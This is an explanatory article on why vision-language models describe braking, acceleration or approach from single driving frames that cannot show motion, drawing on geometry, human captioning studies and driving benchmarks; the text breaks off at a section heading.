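# Unsupported motion claims in vision-language model captions: why still frames lead models to describe acceleration, braking and approaching hazards

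## What one frame shows about motion, and what it leaves open

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about them and, in research on automated driving, describe the road in front of a car. Given a single frame from a dashboard camera, a VLM will often write that a vehicle is braking, that its driver intends to turn, or that the camera car is approaching an intersection. One frame is rarely enough to establish any of these. Researchers discuss such statements as hallucination, meaning model output with no grounding in the input, but they disagree on whether the term should cover a statement that may well be true.

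No published study appears to count how often free captions of driving photographs describe motion that the photograph does not support. The evidence comes instead from related measurements, such as tests of speed estimation, manoeuvre naming and hazard prediction, and from work on captions of video and other pictures. All of it depends on how much a single image can show about motion, which is a matter of geometry and optics.

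### Four kinds of claim

In an invented daytime frame, a grey hatchback is about 20 m ahead in the same lane with its brake lights lit, and beyond it is a junction with a green traffic light. Nothing in the picture is blurred. An invented caption for this frame, "The car ahead is braking as we approach the intersection," contains at least five separate claims.

| Claim | Kind | What in the frame bears on it |
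|---|---|---|
| There is a car ahead | Directly visible | The car itself |
| There is an intersection ahead | Directly visible | The junction and its traffic light |
| The driver ahead is pressing the brake pedal | Supported by a visible cue | Lit brake lights |
| The car ahead is losing speed | Unsupported | Lit brake lights, which fit a standing car equally well |
| The camera car is moving towards the intersection | Unsupported | Nothing, in a sharp frame |

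Telling a supported claim from an unsupported one takes some judgement. Lit brake lights make it more likely that a car is slowing, but the car could also be standing in a queue, which is very common, so the lights alone do not show that it is slowing.

The caption contains no contradicted claim, meaning one that the frame shows to be false, but it would if it ended "at the red light". *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a VLM that describes a "stopped vehicle" as "moving", which could set off a dangerous response from the car. A single frame would contradict "moving" if it showed the vehicle with a door open and the driver standing beside it. But a car at rest in a queue looks just like a car rolling in a queue, so only a later frame or a speed record would expose the error.

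An unsupported motion claim can still be true. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, sorted 5,419 frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, by the speed of the ego vehicle, the car that carries the camera. The car was stopped, which they defined as slower than 1.8 km/h, in 16.6% of the frames. Someone who captioned every frame "we are driving" without looking at any would be right about five times in six. Unsupported motion claims are therefore easy to miss, in part because most would pass a check against what really happened. The stopped frames presumably include many of the car waiting at a junction, where it is especially tempting to write "as we approach the intersection".

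The distinction matters most to a reader who has the caption but not the picture, because such a reader cannot tell what the captioner saw from what it guessed. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that captions increasingly replace images in later steps of a system, for instance as the stored memory of an AI agent. In its benchmark, a text-only model answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "cannot answer from the caption" scores slightly more than blind guessing would on average, or 0.30 on a question with four options. The rule is meant to rank a caption that leaves something out above one that misleads. But if the captioner includes a guess that is right five times in six, it would average 0.83, far more than omitting the detail would, so scoring captions by usefulness can reward claims that the image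 does not support.

### Position, speed and acceleration

A single image shows where a car is in the frame, and one can estimate the car's distance from its size in the image and some knowledge of the camera. The distance is less certain than the position in the image. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, says that cameras allow accurate localisation on the image plane but that 3D localisation from images is challenging.

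Speed is a change of position over time, so it takes two positions:

v ≈ (x₂ − x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions in two frames and Δt is the time between them. Acceleration is a change of speed, so it takes two speeds and therefore three positions:

a ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

Braking, in the sense of losing speed, is a statement about a. With one frame, neither formula has enough terms to begin.

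Extra frames are of limited help, because errors in position grow when used to calculate speed and grow again when used to calculate acceleration. Suppose that each position has a typical error of 0.5 m, independent from frame to frame, and that the frames are 0.5 s apart, like the annotated frames in nuScenes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cameras ran at 12 frames per second and that two frames per second were sampled for annotation. The squares of independent errors add, so the error in speed is √2 × 0.5 / 0.5, or about 1.4 m/s (5 km/h). For acceleration, the three positions have weights 1, −2 and 1, whose squares sum to 6, so the error is √6 × 0.5 / 0.25, or about 4.9 m/s². That is half the acceleration of gravity and close to hard braking, so a car holding a steady speed could appear, over three frames, to be braking hard. Halving the interval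 between frames would double the error in speed and quadruple the error in acceleration.

The assumed 0.5 m is a little generous to the camera. *Time Will Tell* (2022), a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions from camera images, reports average position errors of 0.65 to 0.74 m on nuScenes. Its velocity errors show what earlier frames are worth:

| Earlier timesteps used | Average velocity error (m/s) |
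|---|---|
| 0 | 1.148 |
| 1 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.382 |
| 16 | 0.307 |

The error with one earlier timestep is well below 1.4 m/s, so the arithmetic above overestimates the error of a good detector, probably because it treats the errors in the two frames as independent. A detector that places a car too far away in one frame tends to do the same half a second later, and the subtraction cancels the shared part of the error. Parked cars also lower the average.

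In the row with no earlier timestep, the detector still produced a velocity, with an average error of only 1.1 m/s. This is a learned guess from appearance and setting. In the nuScenes frames that Winter and colleagues used to test estimates of other vehicles' speed, 54% of the marked vehicles were standing still, so an estimate near zero is often a good one on data like this. Other detectors also estimated velocity better when they had earlier information. *BEVDet4D* (2022) reports that adding it cut velocity error from 0.909 to 0.337 m/s, and *BEVFormer* (2022) describes previous camera-based methods as "almost unable to estimate the velocity". In *RoPETR*, Ji, Ni and colleagues (2025) still found velocity to be a substantial bottleneck for a detector that already used earlier frames.

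These limits apply to ordinary cameras. Radar measures speed along the line of sight in a single reading, through the Doppler effect, and some newer lidars (laser scanners) do the same. *AevaScenes* (2026) is a dataset built on such a lidar. For its moving vehicles 200 to 400 m away, detectors given one scan with velocity matched or beat detectors given five scans without it. A photograph contains no such velocity measurement, with one partial exception.

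### The exception: motion blur

A camera sensor collects light over a short exposure, and anything that moves relative to the camera during the exposure leaves a smear. *Optical Flow Estimation from a Single Motion-blurred Image* (2021) describes the smear as following the direction of the relative motion, whether the camera moved or the object did. A blurred frame therefore records a short span of time, in effect many sharp frames laid on top of each other.

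For motion straight across the view the length of the smear is

blur in pixels = focal length × speed × exposure / distance

with the focal length in pixels. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using Imperfect Communication* (2024) gives an equivalent formula, with the size of a pixel written out, and notes that the effect is largest when the motion is parallel to the image plane. For a nuScenes camera, deepdatamininglearning's *NuScenes Dataset Tutorial* lists a focal length of 1,266 pixels (*CoIn3D* (2026) rounds it to 1,250). A car that crosses at 10 m/s, 10 m away, with an exposure of 5 ms, leaves a smear of about 6 pixels in an image 1,600 pixels wide. That is visible if one looks for it. In poor light the exposure lengthens. Scale's *nuScenes by Motional* puts the cap for these cameras at 20 ms, at which the same car would smear over 25 pixels.

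The car in the invented caption, however, is straight ahead, not crossing. *Image as an IMU* (Chen and Clark, 2025) gives the full equations for camera motion, in which movement along the line of sight shifts a point by its distance from the image centre, in pixels, times the movement, divided by the depth. A car 20 m ahead might have a bumper that extends 0.9 m to either side of the centre line. If the camera closes in on it at 10 m/s, which is fast, the edge of the bumper shifts by about 0.14 of a pixel in 5 ms. If both cars travel at the same speed, it does not shift at all. A road sign 10 m ahead and 600 pixels from the image centre smears by 3 pixels in the same 5 ms if the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. Blur in a dashcam frame is therefore evidence mainly of the ego vehicle's own speed and of crossing traffic, and hardly at all of how the car in the caption is moving.

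Chen and Clark show that a machine can estimate camera motion from a single frame when the blur is strong. Their network predicts the direction and length of the blur at every pixel, along with a depth map, and the camera's motion is computed from these. On real indoor recordings with fast camera movement, the errors in rotation speed were 1.22, 0.91 and 1.76 rad/s about the three axes, compared with 4.84, 3.16 and 4.66 rad/s when assuming no rotation. The method needs the focal length, and it needs the exposure time to convert displacement into speed. A VLM given only the picture has neither. The direction is also ambiguous by 180 degrees, because movement to the left leaves the same streak as movement to the right. Chen and Clark resolve this by comparing the frame with the ones before and after it in the video, so this step requires more than a single frame.

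Under good conditions, blur can give a car's speed, but even perfect blur would not reveal whether that speed is changing. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² loses 0.025 m/s during a 5 ms exposure. In the crossing example, that shortens the 6-pixel smear by less than a hundredth of a pixel.

Some cameras also record motion as skew in a single frame. Many sensors read out the image one row at a time, and *Rethinking Video with a Universal Event-Based Representation* (2024) explains that this skews fast-moving objects, an effect known as rolling shutter. The driving images of the Waymo Open Dataset come from cameras of this type, according to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019). The nuScenes cameras expose the whole frame at once, as Fong and colleagues note, so this skew is missing from the dataset used in much of this research.

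### Brake lights, turn signals and the word "approaching"

Most of the other cues are signs that people have learned to connect with motion, and brake lights are the best of them. It is reasonable to judge from one frame whether a lamp is lit, and *TLD* (2024), a dataset of vehicle tail lights, describes earlier detection methods as working mainly from single frames. Those methods were sometimes wrong; *Nighttime Driver Behavior Prediction Using Taillight Signal Recognition via CNN-SVM Classifier* (2023) cites two older brake-light detectors with accuracies of 79% and 81.8%. Even when the reading is correct, a lit brake light shows only that the driver is pressing the pedal. The car may be slowing, braking to hold a constant speed downhill, or standing at a light.

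Published captions blur this difference. For *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving*, Sadrian Zadeh, Basir and Moshiri (2026) had three people with driving experience write ten sentences for each of 600 dashcam frames. The sentences for one frame mention traffic congestion, a green light and many vehicles with their brake lights on, and they describe the nearest car as "braking". In a traffic jam, lit brake lights are at least as consistent with a standing queue. Their model, trained on these sentences, wrote of another picture that a black vehicle "is stopped with its brake lights on". The same cue has therefore led to two incompatible statements about motion, and brake lights alone don't show which is correct.

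The instructions to the writers contain the same tension. Under one guideline, writers should describe only what is explicitly visible and must not speculate about what came before or might come after. Under another, they should describe observable behaviour that affects safety, such as "sudden braking of vehicles ahead". Braking is sudden only in comparison with the moment before, which a single frame does not show.

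Turn signals are hard to read from a single frame because they flash. The frame may catch the lamp while it is dark, and if only one corner of the car is visible, a lit lamp there could be a turn signal or hazard lights. A single frame cannot show flashing, yet one of the trained models described a taxi "with its left turn signal flashing", although none of the ten human sentences for that frame mentions a signal. Even when a signal is on, it shows only that the driver operated a lever. Inferring that the driver intends to turn is a further step, though usually a safe one.

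A pedestrian's posture can also suggest motion. A raised heel and a forward lean are consistent with running, and people easily see movement in such a pose, but the frame does not show whether the pedestrian will stop at the kerb.

None of these cues is enough to support "approaching." "An intersection is ahead," the exact sentence Sadrian Zadeh and colleagues' writers used, states a position, which the frame can confirm or rule out. "We are approaching an intersection" adds that the ego vehicle is moving towards the junction. That would be false of a car waiting at the stop line or backing out of a parking space, but a sharp frame from either could look the same as one from an approaching car. The claim is unsupported unless the frame has other evidence of motion, such as streaks at the edges of the picture or a visible speedometer.

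### From picture to sentence

In a typical VLM, a vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which a language model receives along with the words of the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the systems Winter and colleagues tested, combines the encoder SigLIP-2 with the language model Qwen3-8B. The language model then writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Sadrian Zadeh and colleagues write the probability of a whole caption as a product, P(y | I) = ∏ P(yₛ | y₍<ₛ₎, I), where each word yₛ depends on the image I and on all the words before it. The language prior is what the model would write from word statistics and the question alone, without the image, and it enters through those earlier words. In text about roads, "braking" is a common continuation of "the car ahead is". If the frame fits a braking car, a standing car and a rolling car equally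 well, the image gives no basis for choosing among the three words, so the prior determines the choice. Suppose the model gives "braking" 40%, "stopped" 35% and "driving" 25%. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the caption reads "braking" every time, and the reader can't see that the other two words had a combined probability of 60%. Grammar also makes motion claims more likely, since nearly every natural continuation of "as we" is a verb of motion.

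*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) provides direct evidence that driving answers can come from the prior. It tested six open-source VLMs on yes-or-no questions about driving decisions, once with the road image and once with a blank in its place. The models still made confident driving decisions without the image. The paper's explanation is that a model may recommend braking because braking is associated with the wording of the question, whatever the road looks like. Even with the image, the models differed in whether they favored "yes" or "no". On questions about driving in bad weather, Moondream 2B was right 76.0% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 46.5% when it was "no", while SmolVLM 2.2B was right 43.8% and 85.8% of the time, respectively. These are small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and they had to answer yes or no rather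 than write a free caption, so the figures do not predict what a leading model of late 2026 would write about a photograph. A caption can also leave out motion altogether, an option the test did not allow.

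## People who describe photographs also infer motion and intent

A VLM's language prior reflects its training text, which includes captions that people wrote for photographs. These people often describe what they assume is going on as well as what they can see, so their captions can teach a model to do the same.

### Unwarranted inferences in Flickr30K

Flickr30K is a collection of over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Researchers commonly use it to train and test captioning models. The researchers who built Flickr8K, a subset of the collection, reasoned that workers who knew nothing else about a picture would write only what they could learn from it.

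Van Miltenburg pointed out in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016) that nobody had tested that assumption. One of the photographs shows a young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, standing indoors and looking at each other. One annotator wrote roughly that. The other four placed the pair at work and added what they were talking about, which a photograph cannot show. They described a worker "being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", a manager who talks to an employee "about job performance", a boss who criticises a girl, and employees "talking about work".

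Van Miltenburg calls such additions "unwarranted inferences", statements about the people or things in an image that go beyond the visual data. He looked through part of the collection and sorted the inferences he found into six categories. The road examples in the table are invented for comparison.

| Category | Example from Flickr30K | Similar claim about a road scene |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A boss is scolding a worker | The car ahead is braking |
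| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game | The cars are queueing because of an accident |
| Goal | A man fastens his climbing harness "in order to have some fun" | The driver is slowing down in order to turn |
| Relation | Older people with children around them are the parents | The two vans are travelling together |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer | The van driver is a courier |
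| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American, wherever the photograph was taken | None |

None of Van Miltenburg's six categories of unwarranted inference covers motion as such, though a claim about what a driver intends clearly belongs under "goal". He gave examples without an overall rate, so his study shows that such inferences are easy to find in Flickr30K but not how common they are.

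He worried more about shared guesses than odd ones. Four of the five workers described the man and woman as being at work, and a model trained on their sentences cannot distinguish this shared guess from a visible fact. Collecting more captions would not help if most new writers made the same guess. He also did not want to delete the guesses, because that would make the data less representative of how people describe pictures. He suggested that models might learn separate representations of what a picture shows and what people expect.

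Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) also found unwarranted inferences throughout Dutch and German captions, though again they did not count them. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* compared Dutch, German and English captions of the same 1,014 photographs, with 5,070 captions in each language. Workers often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother, and in all three languages some assumed that an older woman in one picture was the grandmother.

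Their explanation for why workers mention ethnicity may also apply to motion. A worker with a dull picture still has to write something, and may fear that the client will reject a description that is too general. "A car is on the road" could easily seem like too little for a paid task, and "a car is driving down the road" takes no extra effort to write.

Some of the inferences were correct. Three Dutch workers recognised Paris in a picture of someone sitting by a pond, and one of them correctly named the Tuileries garden. An American worker thought the same picture showed the Washington Monument. All four drew on knowledge from outside the frame. One German worker mentioned something out of view without guessing what it was, writing that a crowd was watching an event "not shown in the picture". The workers who saw people in a gym and wrote "watching a game" could also have said that the event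 was not shown.

Guesses in human captions also affect how researchers judge models, because the usual scores measure how closely a model's caption matches the human ones. In *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, van Miltenburg (2020) argued that captions with unwarranted inferences are not a reliable basis for evaluation. Workers had speculated despite guidelines against it. He attributed this partly to the task itself, because workers do not know who will read their captions or why, and it is hard to describe a picture without interpreting it, which often means filling in missing details. He called for more detailed guidelines, informed by what visually impaired readers need, and for automatic checks that captions follow them.

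### VisualCOMET: inference on request

VisualCOMET (2020) is a dataset of intents and events that crowdworkers were asked to infer from film frames. In the first stage, workers saw a frame in which each person had a tag. They wrote two or three events taking place, a likely location, and two to four intents for each event. In the second stage, two workers per event each wrote two to four things that might have happened before it and two to four that might happen after. The dataset contains about 1.47 million inferences for 59,356 images: 584,000 about events before, 586,000 about events after and 295,000 about intents.

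Each inference carries one of those three labels, as does the output of models trained on the data. If a model writes that a man in the water will need help, the reader knows from the label that this is a prediction.

In the second stage, however, the workers also watched short, sped-up clips of what came before and after the frame in the film. The organisers showed them the clips to avoid correct but trivial answers, such as that a person first "needed to be born". The sentences about before and after therefore partly describe what the workers saw, and a model that learns to write them from the frame alone sometimes learns to state things that only the video showed. The workers wrote the intents in the first stage, when they had only the still.

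VisualCOMET's baseline tests also show how much of this kind of inference can come from words. The tests compared versions of the language model GPT-2, trained on different inputs, on how well they picked out the workers' inferences from among 50 candidates. The model scored 33.1% with a written description of the event and place but no image, compared with 18.2% with the image alone. It scored 38.3% with both and 6.9% with no input. Similarly, a model that has written "the car ahead is braking" in a road caption could become more likely to add a claim about why the car is braking.

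### Captions of road scenes

Sadrian Zadeh and colleagues took 600 dashcam frames from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. The captions for these frames mix observation and inference without marking which is which. The paper prints all ten caption sentences for each of five frames. Of these 50 sentences, 13 describe a vehicle as braking, and all 13 also mention its brake lights. Another five describe a car or taxi as "driving" in the ego vehicle's lane, but none mentions a visual cue that it is moving.

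Even if the SUV in "A black SUV is braking in front with its brake lights on" was not slowing down, the reader still learns that its brake lights were on. "A white car is driving in the ego lane nearby" mentions no visible sign of motion, and the car could have been standing still. The writers may have used "driving" to mean that the car was in a traffic lane and not parked, since they used "parked" for cars at the roadside, but the caption used to train a model doesn't include that explanation.

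The guidelines also encouraged inference. Writers had to mention brake lights and turn signals "when relevant to predicting their actions", and to point out cyclists "preparing to cross". Writers were asked to report cues because of what the cues might mean, so it is not surprising that they often included the meaning too.

When such captions are the standard, a model can lose marks for leaving out inferred motion. BLEU, a common score, measures the share of a caption's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in human captions of the same picture, and it penalises captions that are too short. For the frame with the black SUV, "1 black SUV is braking in front with its brake lights on" repeats a human sentence and scores a perfect 1. Removing "braking" lowers the score to about 0.74, although the caption still reports the SUV and its lit brake lights. The score falls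 because sequences such as "SUV is in front" occur in none of the ten human captions, and the caption is now one word shorter than the human caption closest in length. Sadrian Zadeh and colleagues preferred CIDEr and SPICE for road scenes, but those scores also reward agreement with the human captions.

### Implied motion in brains and in a video encoder

People may write about motion in still pictures partly because they perceive it there. Vision scientists call a static depiction of action implied motion. *Interactions between motion and form processing in the human visual system* gives the example of poses in painting and sculpture that nobody could hold for long. It also describes a brain-imaging study by Senior and colleagues, who found that the middle temporal area (MT), a region that analyses visual motion, was more active when people viewed stills with implied motion than stills without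 it. Kourtzi and Kanwisher (2000) reported similar results. In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, MT also responded more strongly to unstable or perilous scenes, where the motion had not started and viewers could at most predict it.

Researchers dispute whether MT responds to implied motion itself. In *Implied Motion Activation in Cortical Area MT*, Lorteije, Jellema and colleagues (2011) recorded from single cells in macaques viewing still images of people and monkeys walking, running, standing or sitting. The MT cells' preferences followed simple features such as orientation and size, not implied motion. A cell that responds to implied motion should prefer figures facing the same direction as the moving dots it prefers, but Lorteije and colleagues found no such correlation. Their brain scans of people also suggested that simple features could explain the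 earlier results.

People get less information about an action from a still frame than from a video. *Action observation* reports that people could tell actions apart at lower thresholds in videos than in static frames, regardless of how the researchers chose the frames. With static frames, performance rarely reached 100% even when extrapolated to a perfectly clear picture.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found something like implied motion in an artificial network. They used two existing models: V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video, and TRIBE v2, which uses the encoder's internal activations to predict how active each part of the human cortex would be. Without changing either model, they adjusted a single still image over 3,000 steps to raise the predicted activity in MT relative to the rest of the cortex. V-JEPA 2 takes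 64 frames as input, so it received 64 copies of the image. All five runs produced radial or diagonal streaks, like a long-exposure photograph of a moving scene. The best image gave a predicted MT activity of 0.49, compared with −0.21 for random noise, on a scale where zero is the baseline.

Bladon and Bent think that training on video taught V-JEPA 2 to respond to signs of motion that a still can contain. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a response to real motion without also testing images that change over time. They also warn that images made to maximise a prediction can exploit quirks of the models. Lorteije and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too, since long slanted lines are a simple visual feature.

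The streaks in the images matter for road captions because they resemble motion blur, which is real evidence of motion. The experiment gives no indication that the encoder treats lit brake lights or a running posture the same way. A sharp photograph of a straight road also has many lines that converge in the distance, whether or not the camera car is moving. Such a road could conceivably activate the same features, but Bladon and Bent did not test road scenes. They also did not connect the encoder to a captioning model, so their result does not show that these features affect a VLM's captions.

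### How much do training captions explain?

Models may learn to make unsupported motion claims because their training captions describe motion. There is fairly direct evidence of this in small models that Sadrian Zadeh and colleagues trained on the BDD100K captions. These models had a vocabulary of only 298 words, all from those captions. When shown photographs from Flickr8K, a general collection, the models still generated captions in which a black car "is braking with its brake lights on" and another "is driving in the ego lane".

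Their final model also had an encoder trained on video, which received copies of one still, much as V-JEPA 2 did in Bladon and Bent's experiment. This could in principle have contributed to the model's motion language. But versions with encoders trained on still images also wrote "braking", at least for frames in their training data, so the captions were enough to teach the word without a video-trained encoder.

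In *Clue*, Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020) provide evidence that the type of training caption affects what a model adds beyond the visible content. They had two linguistics students label 10,000 image-caption pairs by how the text relates to the picture. One label, Action, marks text about an extended process of which the picture shows a single moment, and it applied to 15.68% of the pairs. The human captions came from the web, and one example begins "approaching our campsite". The researchers then trained captioning models with the labels so that a user could request a particular kind of caption. For a picture of a horse and rider in mid-jump, a request for visible content produced "horse and rider jumping a fence", while a request for a story produced "horse competes in the event".

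However, models don't simply reproduce the mix of captions that people write. Half of the labelled captions came from five captioning models. These were less often subjective or story-like than the human captions, and more often described how, when or where the picture was taken. The two halves used different images, which may account for part of the difference. Still, counting the motion claims in a model's training captions isn't enough to predict how often the model will claim motion.

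For large VLMs the explanation is plausible but harder to test, because they learn from much more text and some of their training captions may come from other models. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) quotes a model-written caption that describes envelopes as "likely for mailing purposes", which Van Miltenburg would call a goal. The paper attributes the phrase partly to the language model's earlier training on text, where "envelopes" and "mailing" often occur together. If so, the guess came from ordinary text rather than from a caption, though a second model trained on this caption could then learn it as part of describing pictures. Hallucinated content made up only a small fraction of the captions in the paper, but the four main types were colour, spatial relationships, quantity and specific features, and a claim about motion or intent does not fit easily into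 any of them.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) hypothesizes that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower dataset, may increase hallucination when the captions contain details the model cannot perceive, because the model is trained to predict them anyway. The paper is about the limits of particular models. A caption saying that a car in a sharp frame is losing speed is a more extreme case, because no model could perceive that from the frame.

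A competing explanation is that motion claims arise as the model generates text. According to *PerturboLLaVA* (2025), a model relies less on the image and more on language patterns as its output gets longer. If this is the main cause, motion claims should accumulate towards the end of long captions, whereas if training captions are the main cause, even a one-sentence caption should contain them. Both could contribute, as could an imbalance of answers in driving datasets. A cleaner test would be to train the same VLM twice on the same road photographs, once with the motion claims removed from the captions, and compare what it writes about new photographs, but none of these studies did that.

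### What a caption loses without inference

There is a good case for letting captions go beyond the picture. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) draws on a distinction between descriptions, which give visual information about what an image depicts, and captions, which explain the image or add information. A newspaper caption that only listed what readers could already see would be little use to them. The VisualCOMET paper makes a similar complaint about captioning models. "A man in a black shirt swimming in water" can be technically correct and still miss that the man is trying not to drown. Someone who cannot see the picture would surely want to know that most.

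Guessing at motion can also make a system more accurate. In *Im2Flow*, Gao, Xiong and Grauman (2017) trained a network on 700,000 video frames to predict from a single frame how each part of the picture would move next. Adding these predictions to a program that recognises actions in photographs improved its accuracy on seven datasets. Predicted motion can help to distinguish pull-ups from push-ups, for instance, which may look alike in a still. Gao and colleagues use "hallucinated" as a neutral term for the predicted motion. Their program used the prediction as one input among others and could give it little weight, whereas someone who reads "the car is braking" has no indication that it was a prediction.

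Readers differ in how much interpretation they need, and most crowdworkers never learn who their readers are. Van Miltenburg (2020) discusses one exception, VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, for which workers were instructed to write descriptions that would be useful to someone who is blind. He notes that even these instructions are mostly about what not to write. For the black SUV, a more helpful instruction might be to give both the cue and its likely meaning, as in "its brake lights are on, so it may be slowing down".

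## Naming a car's manoeuvre from a single frame

Free-text descriptions of a road scene are hard to score because the model can be vague about motion or leave it out. When it must choose one manoeuvre from a fixed list, its errors are easy to count.

### One common answer among five

In *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models*, Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2025) wanted to sort recorded drives automatically so that engineers could pick a suitable mix of scenes for training. They recorded drives in Germany over six months and labelled 257 scenes by hand. Each scene lasted 20 seconds, and they based its labels on the middle frame. Given single images and no extra training, VLMs then chose a tag in each of 16 categories. The tags for the ego vehicle's manoeuvre were "moving forward", "stopped", "turning", "lane changing" and "parking".

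The two best models, the open-source LLaVA-1.6-34B and OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision, agreed with the human label about 74% of the time. But the best macro-F1, which gives rare tags the same weight as common ones, was only 35.4%. Rivera and colleagues attribute the high accuracy largely to the dominance of "moving forward" in the data.

The F1 score for one tag is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of frames correctly given the tag, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have had it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average over the tags. The counts below are invented, but they add up to 257 frames, and they show what happens if the answer is always "moving forward".

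| Tag | Frames | Correct answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 190 | 190 | 0.85 |
| Stopped | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane changing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 257 | 190 (73.9%) | 0.17 on average |

With these counts, a program that ignores the image and always answers "moving forward" gets 73.9%, the same accuracy as LLaVA. Its macro-F1 is 17%, about half of LLaVA's, so LLaVA probably used some information from the images, though perhaps not much. If LLaVA also scored about 0.85 on "moving forward", it averaged only about 0.23 on the other four tags. Luck also matters when a tag has so few frames, since one correct answer among the five lane changes would raise macro-F1 by almost 7 points.

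Rivera and colleagues show two scenes that the models often got wrong. In one, the ego vehicle is stationary while a pedestrian crosses directly in front of it, and the models tended to answer "moving forward". In the other, pedestrians are also crossing, but the ego vehicle is further back and still rolling, and the models tended to answer "stopped". This second error cannot come from repeating the most common tag. People on a crossing are a reasonable sign that a car has stopped for them.

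Rivera and colleagues base the label for the second scene on the distance between the car and the crossing, but a car can also stop well short of a crossing. If the annotators saw only the middle frame, some of their labels are guesses too, and a model that agrees with them may still be wrong about the motion.

Rivera and colleagues recommend using several frames to identify manoeuvres. However, their list had an "undefined" tag for weather, time of day and environment but not for manoeuvres, so even a model that could detect an ambiguous frame would have had to guess.

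### DriveBench, with and without the picture

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested more directly whether such answers depend on the image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from DriveLM, a set of human-annotated questions and answers based on nuScenes. The questions cover perception (often what another road user is doing), prediction, planning, and the ego vehicle's own steering and speed. Twelve VLMs answered them with clean images, with images artificially degraded in 15 ways, such as fog, water on the lens or lost frames, and with black images, which left only the text to answer from. By default, the models received single frames, not video.

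A typical perception question gives an object's coordinates and asks for its "moving status". The options are "going ahead", "turn left" and "turn right", none of which fits a stationary car.

According to Xie and colleagues, a model that always answers "Going Ahead" can score over 90% on motion questions in many existing driving benchmarks. They found that this was the correct answer to 78.6% of DriveLM's questions about the ego vehicle's next movement. They therefore chose frames for DriveBench that gave a more even mix of answers. They also removed turns that were hard to recognise without earlier frames or that had only a subtle cue, such as a small turn signal.

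Many models still did about as well on the perception questions without the image:

| Model | Accuracy with image (%) | Accuracy with black image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Random guessing would score about 33%. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going Ahead" every time and scored 50% in every condition, so the best model in the table beat that constant answer by only 10 points. People scored 93.3% on a sample of 15 frames, so the remaining frames must contain useful cues, which the models mostly failed to use.

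The last two models in the table did much worse than random guessing when the image was black. They may have often declined to choose, which would count as an error and so score worse than guessing. Another experiment makes this plausible. When the question mentioned the damage to the image, some models replied that it was "not possible" to determine the moving status, and accuracy mostly fell, with LLaVA-NeXT losing 19.6 points on average.

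A model given a black image still has some evidence, because the question names the camera and the object's position. In one example, a model reasoned that an object near the centre of the front view was probably a vehicle and most probably going ahead, which was a fair guess and openly described as one. In another, Qwen2-VL 72B wrote that the object "appears to be moving forward" since there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping", although a black image could not have shown any. GPT-3.5-turbo, the language model that graded the explanations, gave this answer 75 out of 100, the same score as the answer written with the image.

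Sometimes the score rose when the image was removed. One planning question asked what the ego vehicle could do about an object behind it and to the left. The object was a motorcycle, but with the image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook it for a stop sign, recommended stopping and scored 43 points. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. The reference answer was to keep going at the same speed, so both answers were similarly wrong. The model also did better without the image on multiple-choice questions about the ego vehicle's behaviour, scoring 36.5% compared with 23.0% with the image. Random guessing would give 25%.

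The images could also mislead the model. After Xie and colleagues added artificial motion blur to a scene, GPT-4o said the ego vehicle was "driving fast", which they attribute to the blur. The answer matched the reference and got 100 points, although the evidence was fake. In other cases, GPT-4o mistook a car's orientation for a manoeuvre, for instance reasoning that a car facing slightly left was turning left. These errors come from reading too much into visible cues, so a language prior alone does not explain them.

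The models tested in DriveBench are from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have similar problems. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from tests of Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Scores on three of the 13 main tasks barely changed, while some others fell by up to 60 points. In a multiple-choice version with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images.

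### Clues in the wording

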